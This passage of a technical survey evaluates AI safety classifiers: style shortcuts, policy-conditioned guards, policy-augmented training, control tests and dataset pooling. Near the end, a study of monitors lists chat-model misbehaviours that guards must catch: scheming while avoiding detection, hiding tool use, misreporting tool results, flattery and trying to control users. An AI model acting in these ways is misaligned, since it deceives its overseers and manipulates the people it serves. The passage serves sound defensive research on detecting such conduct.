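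Deleting the telltale words is a cruder alternative. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that deleting the most predictive words reduced the AUC of probes from 1.0 to below 0.10. A score that far below 0.5 means the probes ranked harmless prompts above harmful ones, which losing information shouldn't cause by itself. The deletions may have left the harmful prompts looking unusually harmless, which makes the result a poor measure of how much the probes understood before. The paper also reports a small pilot in which probes trained on matched pairs did much better on new pairs than ordinary probes did.

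One test is to give the classifier harmless prompts written in the style of the harmful set. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace only the harmful part of each prompt, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. After GPT-4o paraphrased a subset to remove the original phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Odd wording may explain some of the errors, because GPT-4o was told to choose replacement words that sound like the originals, which can produce strange sentences. When the language models being probed were asked directly whether the original harmful prompts and ordinary instructions were safe, they were right at least 96% of the time.

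The reverse test gives harmful items the style of the harmless set. Tasawong and colleagues appended words tied to the safe label to 683 harmful prompts. The number NemoGuard missed rose from about 40 to 135, and the number WildGuard missed rose from about 5 to 20. Both tests need a control that uses equally irrelevant text without the cue, like Feng and colleagues' neutral sentences, because some guards change their verdicts whenever the input gets longer or stranger. Someone should also check a sample of the rewritten prompts by hand, since flagging a prompt that is accidentally still harmful will look like a false positive.

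## Giving the guard model the target dataset's policy

In published tests, giving a guard model the target dataset's definition of unsafe content only partly corrects definition mismatch, and it makes some guards' verdicts worse. It relies on a policy-conditioned guard model, which takes a harm policy in its prompt and is meant to apply whatever policy it is given. If this method worked fully, a tester with the target's written guidelines could remove the mismatch without collecting training data.

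### Swapping the policy in the prompt

Policy conditioning changes only the numbered list of categories in Llama Guard's prompt. Under each category, lines that start with "Should not" describe violations and lines that start with "Can" describe exceptions. For example, a hate category might forbid slurs but allow information about discrimination. To adapt the guard to another dataset, the tester replaces the list with that dataset's categories and definitions. The guard then reports violations by their numbers in the new list.

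A guard trained with the same list of categories in every example could ignore the list and still predict the right labels. Inan and colleagues therefore varied the list during training. In some examples they removed categories that the text didn't violate, which left the label unchanged. In others they removed every category that the text did violate and changed the label to safe. They also shuffled the numbering so that the guard couldn't memorise which number meant which harm.

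They then tested the guard on OpenAI Moderation. Without adaptation, its AUPRC was 0.837. Putting OpenAI's categories and short descriptions in the prompt raised it to 0.847. Adding two to four examples per category, including safe ones that looked unsafe, raised it to 0.872, above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own tool. Most of the gain came from the examples, which somebody has to choose and label. The categories may have added only 0.01 because they had little influence on the guard, or because OpenAI's categories and the guard's own lead to similar verdicts on these texts.

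### Guards built to take any policy

Nandwana and colleagues built Roblox Guard 1.0 to work with changing taxonomies. They fine-tuned a general-purpose model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 384,233 examples from Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails and their own synthetic data. Each dataset kept its own categories and definitions, so the training data covered several policies. Many examples include reasoning, and the order of the reasoning, verdict and category varies so that the model doesn't depend on one format.

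These are its F1 scores on five datasets that were not in its training data. SafeRLHF contains chat model answers labelled for harm, and BingoGuard is a competing guard model of the same size.

| Test set | Roblox Guard 1.0 | Llama Guard 3 8B | Best rival guard | Roblox Guard without synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 79.1 | 50.9 | 75.7 (BingoGuard) | 74.8 |
| SafeRLHF | 69.9 | 53.7 | 68.7 (BingoGuard) | 64.5 |
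| HarmBench (responses) | 85.7 | 84.9 | 86.4 (BingoGuard) | No valid output |
| XSTest | 86.4 | 88.3 | 94.9 (BingoGuard) | 77.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.3 | 79.4 | 82.1 (ShieldGemma) | 49.2 |

Roblox Guard leads on two of the five. SafeRLHF is not a fully independent test, because seven of its eight authors also worked on BeaverTails. Roblox Guard came last of the seven models compared on OpenAI Moderation, even though its prompt contained the taxonomy, so training on several policies evidently doesn't guarantee good results on a new one.

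The most informative result comes from Roblox's own benchmark, where the guard scored 79.6. Nandwana and colleagues say it did so without task-specific tuning. But about 45% of its training examples are synthetic, and a language model wrote their prompts from a policy document listing the safety categories, so its training probably covered the Roblox policy. When they left out the synthetic data, the score fell to 20.3. Flagging every item would score 47, since 892 of the benchmark's 2,872 items are unsafe. A guard trained on three public datasets, each with its own taxonomy, was thus of little use on a fourth taxonomy that appeared only in its prompt.

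OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead reasons about the policy before giving a verdict. With a custom policy, it did well in Chua and colleagues' test but badly in Harsh and colleagues' comparison.

### Guards compared with their own base models

A guard's base model is the general model its developers fine-tuned. Comparing the two on the same prompts and policy shows what the safety training added or removed. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for five guards in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*. They treated the MLCommons taxonomy as the seen policy because most of these guards were trained on something close to it. The main unseen policy came from a financial-risk dataset with 2,333 test prompts and categories such as confidential disclosure and financial services misconduct. Each guard kept its official prompt format, with the target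 dataset's definitions in place of its own.

Llama Guard takes the whole list of policy categories at once. ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian check one category at a time, and a prompt counts as unsafe if any check is positive. With these two models, an eight-category policy takes eight runs, each of which can produce a false alarm.

These are the F1 scores for safe or unsafe, taken from the paper's tables because its running text gives slightly different numbers (0.62 for Llama Guard 3 8B on financial risks, for example):

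| Guard | Aegis 2.0 (seen policy): guard | Aegis 2.0: base model | Financial risks (unseen policy): guard | Financial risks: base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

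On the seen policy, guards and base models score about the same, except for Llama Guard 3 8B, which scores lower. On financial risks, four of the five guards score 3 to 16 points below their base models. The drop from Aegis to financial risks is less informative, because the share of unsafe prompts probably differs between the two sets.

Llama Guard 3 1B is the exception, but it is not much of a success. On financial risks, its base model had 98% recall and 38% precision, so it raised about 1.6 false alarms for every unsafe prompt in the set. Each false alarm is a safe prompt, so at most about 39% of the set is unsafe, and flagging everything would give an F1 of at most 0.56. The base model scored about that, and the guard scored only slightly higher.

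A badly placed threshold doesn't easily explain the largest guards' losses. Llama Guard 3 8B and its base model had nearly the same precision on financial risks (0.80 and 0.79), but the guard caught 55% of the unsafe prompts and the base model caught 83%. Lowering the guard's threshold would raise its recall, but probably also lower its precision. ShieldGemma-9B was worse than its base model on both measures. By contrast, ShieldGemma-2B raised almost no false alarms and caught 48% of the unsafe prompts, so a lower threshold might close much of its 16-point gap.

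In Liu and colleagues' tests, four of the five guards were better than their base models at naming the violated category of a financial policy. Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 of 0.53 against its base model's 0.50, and ShieldGemma-2B had 0.44 against 0.19. These results conflict with the paper's conclusion that general models consistently beat guards on unseen policies. A guard can only name a financial policy's categories if the policy text influences its output, so these guards do use the list of categories to some extent, though they still call many violations safe.

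### Augmented Policy Training

Liu and colleagues suspected that guards memorise the policy they see in training. Their method, Augmented Policy Training, adds a second copy of each training prompt with a changed policy. They started from 24,096 prompts in Aegis 2.0 and made two kinds of policy change.

For category deletion, they removed one to five random categories from the policy and renumbered the rest. Each prompt keeps its safe or unsafe label, because the policy always retains at least one of the categories an unsafe prompt violates, but the category number in the correct answer may change. This produced 16,344 examples.

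**Guideline editing.** They gave each safe prompt to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked it to change the policy so that the prompt became unsafe. Claude could edit an existing category or, if none fitted, write a new one. Plainly harmless prompts kept their safe label. For "List of perverse words to call someone", Claude added a rule to the harassment category against providing lists of insults. For a question about whether it is fine to eat any animal, it wrote a new category on the ethical treatment of animals. This produced 7,752 examples, of which 4,788 have a new category.

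The same prompt now appears with different policies, sometimes with different correct answers, so a model can't answer every example correctly from the prompt alone. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two small general models on the combined 48,192 examples and compared the results with ordinary fine-tuning on Aegis 2.0. The table gives recall for Do-Not-Answer, which has no safe prompts.

| Model | Aegis 2.0, F1 | Financial risks, F1 | Financial risks, F1 for naming the category | Do-Not-Answer, recall |
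|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, no training | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Augmented Policy Training | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2-2B, no training | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Augmented Policy Training | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.57 |

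The 1B Llama model gained 12 points on financial risks over ordinary fine-tuning, and its score of 0.83 is well above the 0.65 of Llama Guard 3, which is eight times larger. For Gemma, the method only reversed the loss from ordinary fine-tuning, and the trained model scored no better than the untrained one (0.80 against 0.81). It caught more unsafe prompts (81% against 72%), but its precision fell from 0.93 to 0.80. On Do-Not-Answer, it did worse than either alternative.

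Ordinary fine-tuning almost eliminated both models' ability to name the financial categories. Augmented Policy Training restored it and raised scores to roughly twice those of the untrained models. This is the clearest evidence that the method makes a model depend more on the policy text, because a general tendency to flag more prompts can't explain the improvement.

Liu and colleagues also tested category deletion and guideline editing separately on financial risks, with the 1B Llama model. Deletion alone gave an F1 of 0.77 and editing alone 0.67, compared with 0.83 for both together. Duplicating the training data gave 0.67, and shuffling the order of the categories gave 0.73. With guideline editing alone, recall was 100% and precision 50%. Liu and colleagues say that this model flagged everything, but its precision would then have equaled the share of unsafe prompts, which is at most about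 39%.

Some of the improvement on financial risks may have other causes.

- The changes raise the share of unsafe training examples from 51% to 67%, because guideline editing turns safe prompts into unsafe ones and never the reverse. That alone makes a model flag more. Duplicating the data presumably leaves the share at 51%, so the duplication test doesn't rule this out.
- Liu and colleagues used 800 other prompts from the financial-risk dataset as validation data while developing their models. The financial policy was absent from training, but it probably influenced their choices. The existing guards had no such help.
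- Claude's new categories were always number 13, and the correct answer in all those examples is "unsafe" under category 13. No other training example has a policy that long, so its length is a shortcut cue. The cue can't help with the eight financial categories. It could help on AILuminate, a benchmark with 14 categories and only unsafe prompts, where recall rose from 0.83 to 0.92 for the Llama model.

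Two more test sets had no role in development, but both contain only unsafe prompts, so they can't be used to measure false alarms. On MedSafetyBench, which covers medical ethics, the 1B model's recall was 0.99, compared with 0.95 before any training and 0.68 for Llama Guard 3 8B. On AIR-BENCH 2024, which is based on regulations and company policies, the 1B model's recall was 0.77, compared with 0.90 before training and 0.61 for Llama Guard 3 8B. Llama Guard 3 8B was much better at naming the violated category, with an F1 of 0.30 against the 1B model's 0.14 on MedSafetyBench and 0.54 against 0.23 on AIR-BENCH 2024.

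I would still prefer Augmented Policy Training to ordinary fine-tuning for a small guard that has to serve several policies. For a single unseen policy, I would start by prompting the general model with that policy, which takes less work than training, and check whether a guard does better.

### Two ways a trained classifier ignores its prompt

Fine-tuning can also teach a model one task so thoroughly that it keeps doing that task when the prompt asks for a different one. Martin and Roger show two forms of this in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, a May 2026 study from the Anthropic Fellows Program. They trained Qwen3 models to answer with a single token whether a conversation met the criteria in the prompt. The training conversations were synthetic and labeled by whether the user wanted help causing cyber harm.

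They call the first failure overflowing. The trained model's prompt covered only cyber attacks, but the model also began to flag conversations about chemical harms and misinformation. It had become a general harm classifier. On a target dataset with a narrower policy than the training data, such a guard produces false positives that changing the category list won't remove.

The second failure is sticking. When they showed the model the same kind of cyber conversations but asked "Is the user French?", it kept saying yes to the harmful ones, although it had answered correctly before training. They link both failures to shortcut learning, since the model infers its task from the training data rather than the prompt.

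A policy-conditioned guard sticks to its training policy when the data look familiar, so it may follow a new policy on unusual texts and ignore it on texts like those it was trained on. Many safety datasets draw on the same Anthropic prompts, so a guard will often receive familiar texts with a new policy. Relabelling the guard's training prompts under a new policy is a particularly good test for this.

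General instruction-following training after the classification training largely corrected both failures, with only a slight loss on the original cyber task. The paper reports the effect sizes only as charts of the model's confidence. The demonstrations cover one trained task and a few alternatives, so they don't show how often deployed guards fail this way.

How the training policies vary probably matters too. Inan and colleagues trained on texts that became safe when the category they violated was removed, which should counteract overflowing. Augmented Policy Training has no such examples, since every changed verdict goes from safe to unsafe. A model could learn from it to apply added rules without learning to stop applying removed ones.

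### The companion-chat test

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, October 2026) studies chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, and compares guards with and without the target policy. The 13-category policy covers familiar harms such as hate speech and self-harm, as well as harms within the relationship, such as manipulation, control and disregard for the user's feelings.

One of their test sets, CompanionHarm, has 1,391 real conversations, of which 971 are safe. Llama Guard 3 8B classified 73.11% correctly with its own policy and 73.04% with the companion policy, a difference of one conversation. Labeling every conversation safe would score 69.8%. Llama Guard's accuracy and F1 of 27.47 with the companion policy imply that it caught only 71 of the 420 unsafe conversations and wrongly flagged 26 safe ones.

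Liao and colleagues also tested three guards on 857 generated dialogues, 528 of them unsafe. The accuracies below come from the paper, and the counts are calculated from its accuracy and F1 figures.

| Guard | Companion policy in the prompt | Accuracy | Unsafe dialogues caught (of 528) | Safe dialogues flagged (of 329) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | No | 48.9% | 120 | 30 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Yes | 46.7% | 82 | 11 |
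| Qwen3Guard-8B | No | 54.6% | 249 | 110 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Yes | 51.8% | 160 | 45 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | No | 52.3% | 190 | 71 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | Yes | 59.6% | 244 | 62 |

Only gpt-oss-safeguard improved on both measures. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard flagged less of everything when given the new policy. They scored zero on all four relationship categories (disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity), while gpt-oss-safeguard scored 22.86 on control, 11.54 on infidelity and zero on the other two. Even gpt-oss-safeguard's 59.6% accuracy is below the 61.6% that flagging everything would give.

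The generated dialogues are a hard test because most of the safe examples are unsafe conversations cut off just before the first harmful reply, so a guard has to notice what that one reply adds. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, labeled the dialogues, but it agreed closely with human annotators on a sample (a kappa of 0.95).

Liao and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 16,846 examples labelled under the companion policy. On the 1,391 held-out real conversations, the fine-tuned guard caught 133 unsafe ones, up from 71, but flagged 81 safe ones, up from 26. Its accuracy again barely changed, at 73.5%. The labelled examples changed the guard's behaviour more than the written policy did, but it still missed about two thirds of the unsafe conversations.

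### Control tests for a policy prompt

A good score with the target policy in the prompt doesn't show that the policy had any effect. The guard might have scored as well without it. Testers can find out by running the same items with four different prompts and changing nothing else:

1. **No policy.** The prompt asks whether the text is unsafe and gives no categories. If the guard's format requires a list, the tester uses its default one.
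2. **The right policy.** The prompt contains the target dataset's guidelines, including the exceptions, and not only the category names.
3. **A wrong policy.** The prompt contains a policy of similar length and format that covers none of the harms in the dataset, such as rules on spam and paid promotions. A guard that follows it should call nearly everything safe.
4. **An inverted rule.** The target policy's prohibitions become permissions and its exceptions become violations. A guard that follows it should reverse most of its verdicts.

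The next table shows invented balanced accuracies for three guards, always measured against the target dataset's original labels:

| Policy in the prompt | Guard A | Guard B | Guard C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Right | 85% | 74% | 80% |
| Wrong | 52% | 74% | 79% |
| Inverted | 18% | 73% | 76% |

Guard A follows the policy. Its score falls to about chance with the wrong policy because it flags almost nothing, and to 18% with the inverted rule because it gives the opposite answers. Guard B doesn't use the policy. Guard C gains six points with the right policy, but it gains five with a wrong one, so only one point comes from the policy's content. A tester who ran only the first two prompts would conclude that the policy works for Guard C.

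An unchanged score is a strong warning, but testers should also count the verdicts that changed, since changes in both directions can cancel out. In the companion-chat test, Llama Guard's accuracy on the generated dialogues fell by only 2.2 points with the new policy, but the model flagged 93 dialogues instead of 150, so at least 57 verdicts changed. If no verdicts change, the guard isn't using the policy. If some do, the tester should report how many changed to match the target label. When 40 verdicts change and 30 of them become correct, chance alone would produce such a lopsided split about once in 450 tries.

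It is better to invert rules that differ between real products, such as those on profanity, gambling or religious content. A guard that keeps flagging this content when the prompt permits it will over-flag for any operator who allows it. Inverting a rule against bomb instructions is less useful, because the guard's developers may have trained it to flag them whatever the prompt permits, and most operators would want that.

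**Items on which two policies disagree** make a stricter test. A definition audit supplies them, such as the request for free bestsellers that only Qwen3Guard's policy forbids. The guard judges each item once under each policy and passes only if both verdicts are right. A guard that ignores the policy gives the same verdict twice and fails every item, however good its overall score. Half the items should resemble the guard's training data, because sticking appears there. The disagreements should go in both directions, so that the guard has to stop flagging some things and start flagging others.

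The tester should run the general base model on the same tests with the same policies. If the base model passes more of the disputed items than the guard does, the safety training has made the guard less able to follow a policy, and the base model is a better candidate that needs no further training.

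## Training on several datasets together

A guard model trained on one dataset learns that dataset's writing style along with its harm policy. Training on several datasets at once, called pooling, should weaken the style cues. For example, WildGuardMix's harmless prompts tend to be questions, but ForbiddenQuestions consists of harmful questions, so a question mark is a poor predictor of the label when the two are pooled. Pooling also covers more kinds of harm and more kinds of users.

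Pooling datasets works only if each added source contains both labels. Otherwise the model can learn to predict the label from features that merely identify the source. Pooling also mixes different definitions of harm, and more varied text doesn't resolve conflicts between them. Lin and colleagues found that a classifier trained on six older toxicity datasets together did worse on ToxicChat than one trained on the best of the six alone.

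### What a classifier learns from contradictory labels

Suppose two datasets contain the same type of prompt, such as requests for insults to use at a comedy roast. Dataset A labels all *n*_A of its copies unsafe, and dataset B labels all *n*_B of its copies safe. If nothing in the text reveals which dataset a prompt came from, the classifier has to give the whole type one score, *q*. Training minimises the log loss, which for these prompts is

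*L*(*q*) = −*n*_A log *q* − *n*_B log(1 − *q*).

Its slope is −*n*_A / *q* + *n*_B / (1 − *q*), which is zero at

*q* = *n*_A / (*n*_A + *n*_B).

The score is therefore the share of these prompts that came from A. With 8,000 of them in A and 2,000 in B, it is 0.8. If the threshold is below 0.8, the classifier is right on every such prompt in A's test set and wrong on every one in B's. If the threshold is above 0.8, the reverse is true. If the type makes up 15% of each test set and the classifier is otherwise perfect, its accuracy is 100% on one set and 85% on the other. Training on ten times as much data in the same proportions would give the same result.

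A separate, higher threshold for traffic like B's would let the roast requests through, but also every unsafe prompt that scores between the old and new thresholds.

Real prompts usually contain some hint of their origin. The best score for a disputed prompt *x* is then P(A | *x*), the probability that it came from A given its text, so on these prompts the classifier acts as a detector of dataset A. It can do well on held-out items from both datasets, so testing on a random split of the pool does not reveal the conflict. On a new dataset, it flags a roast request written in A's style and passes the same request written in B's. A tester can check for this by rewriting some of B's disputed prompts in A's style and counting how many verdicts change.

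### Six ways to combine the datasets

Developers can handle such a conflict in several ways. The scores below are for the roast requests. A has 8,000 of them and B has 2,000, and nothing in the text indicates which dataset a request came from.

| Method | Score after training | On a dataset never seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenate | 0.8 | Follows A, which has more of these prompts |
| Balance by source | 0.5 | The verdict depends on small differences in wording |
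| Mark each item with its source | 1 with A's mark, 0 with B's | No correct mark exists |
| Attach each source's policy | 1 with A's policy, 0 with B's | Follows the new dataset's policy, if the guard uses the text |
| Relabel everything under one policy | 1 or 0 | Follows the chosen policy, whatever the new dataset's rules are |
| Drop the disputed type | No direct training | Depends on which other prompts the text resembles |

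Balancing the datasets stops the largest one from dominating, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement between them. Weighting items by the size of their dataset didn't improve Fomin's scores on left-out datasets either.

Adding a source mark to each prompt, such as the dataset name at the start, resolves the conflict between datasets in training, but the operator must then choose which policy to apply at deployment. The operator can use the mark of the source whose policy is closest to their own, which a definition audit would identify. If the operator leaves the mark out, the guard receives a kind of input that was not in its training data. Developers could prepare the guard for this by removing the mark from some training items at random, but the score for unmarked roast requests would then be 0.8 again.

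Attaching policies avoids that problem in principle, since an operator can always write a policy. But if every item from a source carries the same policy text, the text is only a source mark. The policies therefore have to vary within each source, as they do in Augmented Policy Training. The disputed prompts then become useful training data, because only the policy reliably explains their labels.

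Relabelling requires a person or a model to read each text again. A rule that only translates label names can't remove a conflict between datasets. Machlovi and colleagues write GuardEval's merging step as a function from each dataset's labels to one shared set. If a text is labelled "hate speech" in A and "safe" in B, such a function maps the labels to "unsafe" and "safe", which still contradict each other. GuardZoo relabelled its texts for this reason.

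In *EXPGUARD*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) also relabelled their training data under one taxonomy of 13 harm categories. Three language models from different companies labelled each item, and it stayed in the data only if at least two models chose the same category. Even an item that all three called unsafe was removed if each chose a different category. This rule removed 4.8% of the prompts written for specialised domains. It gives consistent labels but leaves fewer borderline cases to learn from.

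A compromise is to keep the original labels and add reasons for them. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) did this with WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0. It gave each conversation, its correct label and that dataset's taxonomy to the language model DeepSeek-R1, which wrote an explanation to train a guard. For a roast request, DeepSeek-R1 would presumably write a convincing argument for "unsafe" under one taxonomy and for "safe" under the other. Such conflicting explanations help a guard only if it is also told which taxonomy applies.

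### One fixed policy or each source's own

*GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest test of attaching policies. It pools six sources: Aegis, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, SafeRLHF, the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench, and rules on human resources and education from the GuardSet-X dataset. It caps most parts at 3,000 safe and 3,000 unsafe items, which cuts WildGuardMix from 86,759 items to 6,000. The pool has about 49,000 items and 19 taxonomies.

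They trained two general models on this pool by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts. One followed RSafe, an existing method that puts the same list of policies in every prompt. For the other, each prompt listed a sample of categories from the item's own taxonomy, and the model had to name the one violated. Neither model was trained on the datasets below.

| Model and training | OpenAI Moderation, accuracy | OpenAI Moderation, F1 | HEx-PHI, recall | T2T, accuracy |
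|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no safety training | 87.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 93.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one fixed policy list | 78.8 | 72.2 | 97.3 | 98.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, each source's policy | 85.1 | 76.7 | 94.8 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, no safety training | 85.3 | 77.1 | 97.6 | 97.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, one fixed policy list | 78.6 | 70.6 | 97.9 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, each source's policy | 83.4 | 75.1 | 97.9 | 98.5 |

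On OpenAI Moderation, pooling under a fixed list lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points compared with no training. Attaching each source's policy recovered 5 to 6 of those points, though part of the gain may come from the request to name a category, which the fixed-list version didn't have. The two versions barely differ on HEx-PHI, a set of blunt harmful instructions, and T2T, a set of synthetic questions and answers. That fits the derivation, because nearly every policy forbids the harms in these sets. Li and colleagues also used answers to Do-Not-Answer, but 91% of those answers are safe, and every trained version scored about 92%.

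The full method starts with a short round of ordinary fine-tuning and adds a reward for the right category. Li and colleagues report that it raised Qwen2.5's average accuracy on the four unseen sets from 86.9% to 92.8%. Most of the gain comes from HEx-PHI, which has no safe items. On the other three sets, the average gain is 1.4 points.

In the same comparison, a large training set didn't make up for missing policies. GuardReasoner, a guard trained without a taxonomy on more than 127,000 items from several benchmarks, got an F1 of 61.6 on OpenAI Moderation. Its base model and usual prompt format are also different, so its training mix is only one possible reason for this score.

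Results are weaker on a more demanding target. *Shieldstral* reports an F1 of 61.1% on its fine-grained test taxonomy after fine-tuning on public datasets alone, and presents this as generalisation to unseen policies. Before any safety training, the model had an accuracy of 37.8% and scored zero on the other measures. If those figures describe safe-or-unsafe verdicts, the model flagged nothing, and about 62% of the items are unsafe. Flagging every item would then give an F1 of about 77%, which is higher than the fine-tuned model's 61.1%.

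### Removing one part of the mix

An ablation retrains a model without one component to find out what the component contributed. Interpreting one requires knowing what is in the mix. These are the 384,233 examples behind Roblox Guard 1.0, from the counts that Nandwana and colleagues give:

| Source | Examples | Share of the mix | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 99,481 | 26% | 55% |
| WildGuardMix | 86,717 | 23% | 38% |
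| Aegis | 24,204 | 6% | 44% |
| Synthetic, answers by Llama | 53,840 | 14% | 45% |
| Synthetic, answers by Mistral | 59,982 | 16% | 74% |
| Synthetic, answers by Qwen | 60,009 | 16% | 77% |

The counts do not appear to be balanced by source. The synthetic part may also have introduced a cue, because three quarters of the answers from Mistral and Qwen are unsafe, compared with fewer than half of Llama's. A guard could partly predict the label by recognising which model wrote the answer.

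As the previous section described, the guard's score on Roblox's own benchmark collapsed without the synthetic data. On other benchmarks, the average loss was larger when the test set shared no source with the training mix. Removing the synthetic data lowered F1 by an average of 4.2 points on the six tests built from Aegis, WildGuardMix and BeaverTails, and by 10 points on four unrelated tests (OpenAI Moderation, ToxicChat, XSTest and SafeRLHF). A developer who looked only at the familiar tests would have underestimated the synthetic data's benefit on unrelated tests by more than half. The ablation also shrinks the training set by 45%, with no control of equal size, so it can't separate the effect of the synthetic data's variety from that of its quantity.

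ExpGuard covers finance, medicine and law, where a harmful request can hide behind a technical term. Of its 56,653 training items, 19,907 come from those domains. Another 8,859 are real users' prompts and 27,887 come from human-written safety datasets. Older mixes leaned much further towards machine-written text. By Choi and colleagues' count, WildGuardMix in 2024 had 1,888 items from real users and 9,491 written by people, which leaves 87% synthetic. They removed each part of their own mix in turn and measured F1:

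| Training mix | Public benchmarks, prompts | Public benchmarks, responses | ExpGuardTest, prompts | ExpGuardTest, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 85.7 | 78.5 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| Without domain data | 85.1 | 77.9 | 85.3 | 92.0 |
| Without real users' prompts | 84.1 | 77.9 | 93.2 | 92.3 |
| Without human-written data | 81.3 | 73.9 | 93.4 | 92.3 |

Human-written data looks the most valuable for the public benchmarks, but it is also the largest part of the mix, at 49%. The prompt score fell by about 1.6 points for every 10,000 human-written items removed and 1.8 points for every 10,000 real users' prompts removed. The two kinds therefore seem about equally useful for their size, although the loss may not be proportional to the number of items removed.

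The domain data matters for classifying prompts on ExpGuardTest, which comes from the same pipeline, but hardly matters for classifying responses. ExpGuard beats WildGuard on responses by 15.3 points (92.7 to 77.4), and still leads by 14.6 points when trained without the domain data. The most likely explanation for the remaining lead is the labelling, because the same three language models labelled the training data and supplied the first labels of the test. People with banking experience then checked the financial items and agreed closely with the models, but there weren't enough resources to check the medical and legal items.

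A guard model can also get worse in some categories as its coverage broadens. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested successive versions of Llama Guard against published rules from eight domains. (Its dataset is also called GuardSet-X and is unrelated to the multilingual guard PolyGuard.) From version 2 to version 4, F1 rose from 49.7 to 62.1 on social media messages but fell from 64.4 to 6.0 on breaches of the EU's data protection law. Meta changed more than the training data between versions, so these results don't prove that new data caused the drop, but they are a reason to retest old categories.

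### Adding datasets one at a time

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 on three progressively larger mixes of datasets. The first contained only Aegis and WildGuardMix, so SafeRLHF and BeaverTails were unseen, though BeaverTails and Aegis both use Anthropic's prompts. Training on this mix raised accuracy from 79.2% to 86.0% on SafeRLHF and from 76.4% to 77.9% on BeaverTails. Including training data from those two datasets added a further 2 to 3 points of accuracy on each.

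The third mix, with all six sources, raised the average over the four tests from 84.4 to 85.7. The paper says that none of the three runs had the preliminary fine-tuning round, but its results for the third run are identical to those it reports elsewhere for training *with* that round. Without the round, the six-source average is 82.3, lower than for either smaller mix. All three runs probably had the round, because the six-source model without it named the right category only 54% of the time, while the smaller mixes reached 73% and 76%. Until someone confirms this, the increase from 84.4 to 85.7 is weak evidence that more sources help.

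Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) use a cleaner design in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained guards on 85,164 conversations, then tested them on seven kinds of chat-model misbehaviour deliberately left out of the training data. They then added the test sets to the training data, first one at a time and then all except the one under test. The figures are the recall of a guard built on Gemma 2 9B, with its threshold set to flag 1% of safe conversations like those in training.

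| Misbehaviour | Original mix | One set added (range over six) | Caught by any of those six guards | One guard, all six sets added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken answers | 46.3 | 44.9–59.9 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| Inventing or misreporting tool results | 0.6 | 0.4–28.4 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Hiding tool use | 2.8 | 1.0–20.8 | 23.5 | 40.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.0–0.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Scheming (planning harm while avoiding detection) | 37.1 | 30.7–57.5 | 58.4 | 81.6 |
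| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 45.7–56.1 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 82.0–87.0 | 90.7 | 88.5 |

Adding one dataset often helped and sometimes hurt. Jailbreak data raised recall on scheming from 37.1% to 57.5%, while insecure code lowered it to 30.7%. Some gains come from added data that resembles the test set. For example, data on hidden tool use helped most with misreported tool results. The fourth column controls for this because it includes the benefit of any similar dataset, but no single guard in that column was trained on all six datasets.

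For scheming and hidden tool use, joint training was clearly better than using the six separate guards together. For most other failures it was worse or about equal. On all six base models that Feng and colleagues tried, joint training was better at catching scheming and worse at catching attempts to control the user. They conclude that diverse training data helps with some failures but not reliably. The comparison is a little unfair to joint training, because each separate guard may flag 1% of safe conversations, so the six together may flag up to 6%, while the joint guard may flag only 1%.

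The added sets also contain only unsafe conversations, and the threshold comes from ordinary chat, so this test might barely penalize a guard that learned to flag anything with a tool call. One team defined all seven kinds of failure, so the experiment measures the value of variety without the label conflicts that real pooled datasets contain.

### Test sets that also supplied training data

Training on several datasets together leaves fewer for testing transfer, because a classifier's score on a dataset it trained on is not evidence of transfer, even if the developers held out the official test split. Roblox Guard has the best F1 in its comparison on five of the six tests built from its training sources, but on only two of the five unfamiliar tests in the previous section.

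ExpGuard's public benchmarks include Aegis 2.0, which supplied some of its training prompts, and BeaverTails, whose prompts derive from an Anthropic collection that is also in its training data. Removing the human-written data takes out both sources, so part of the performance drop in that ablation comes from losing training data related to the benchmarks. *UniGuard* uses only 1,000 cases from WildGuardMix, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, sampled to include both clear and difficult ones. Even a good score on ToxicChat is therefore a result on a source used in its training.

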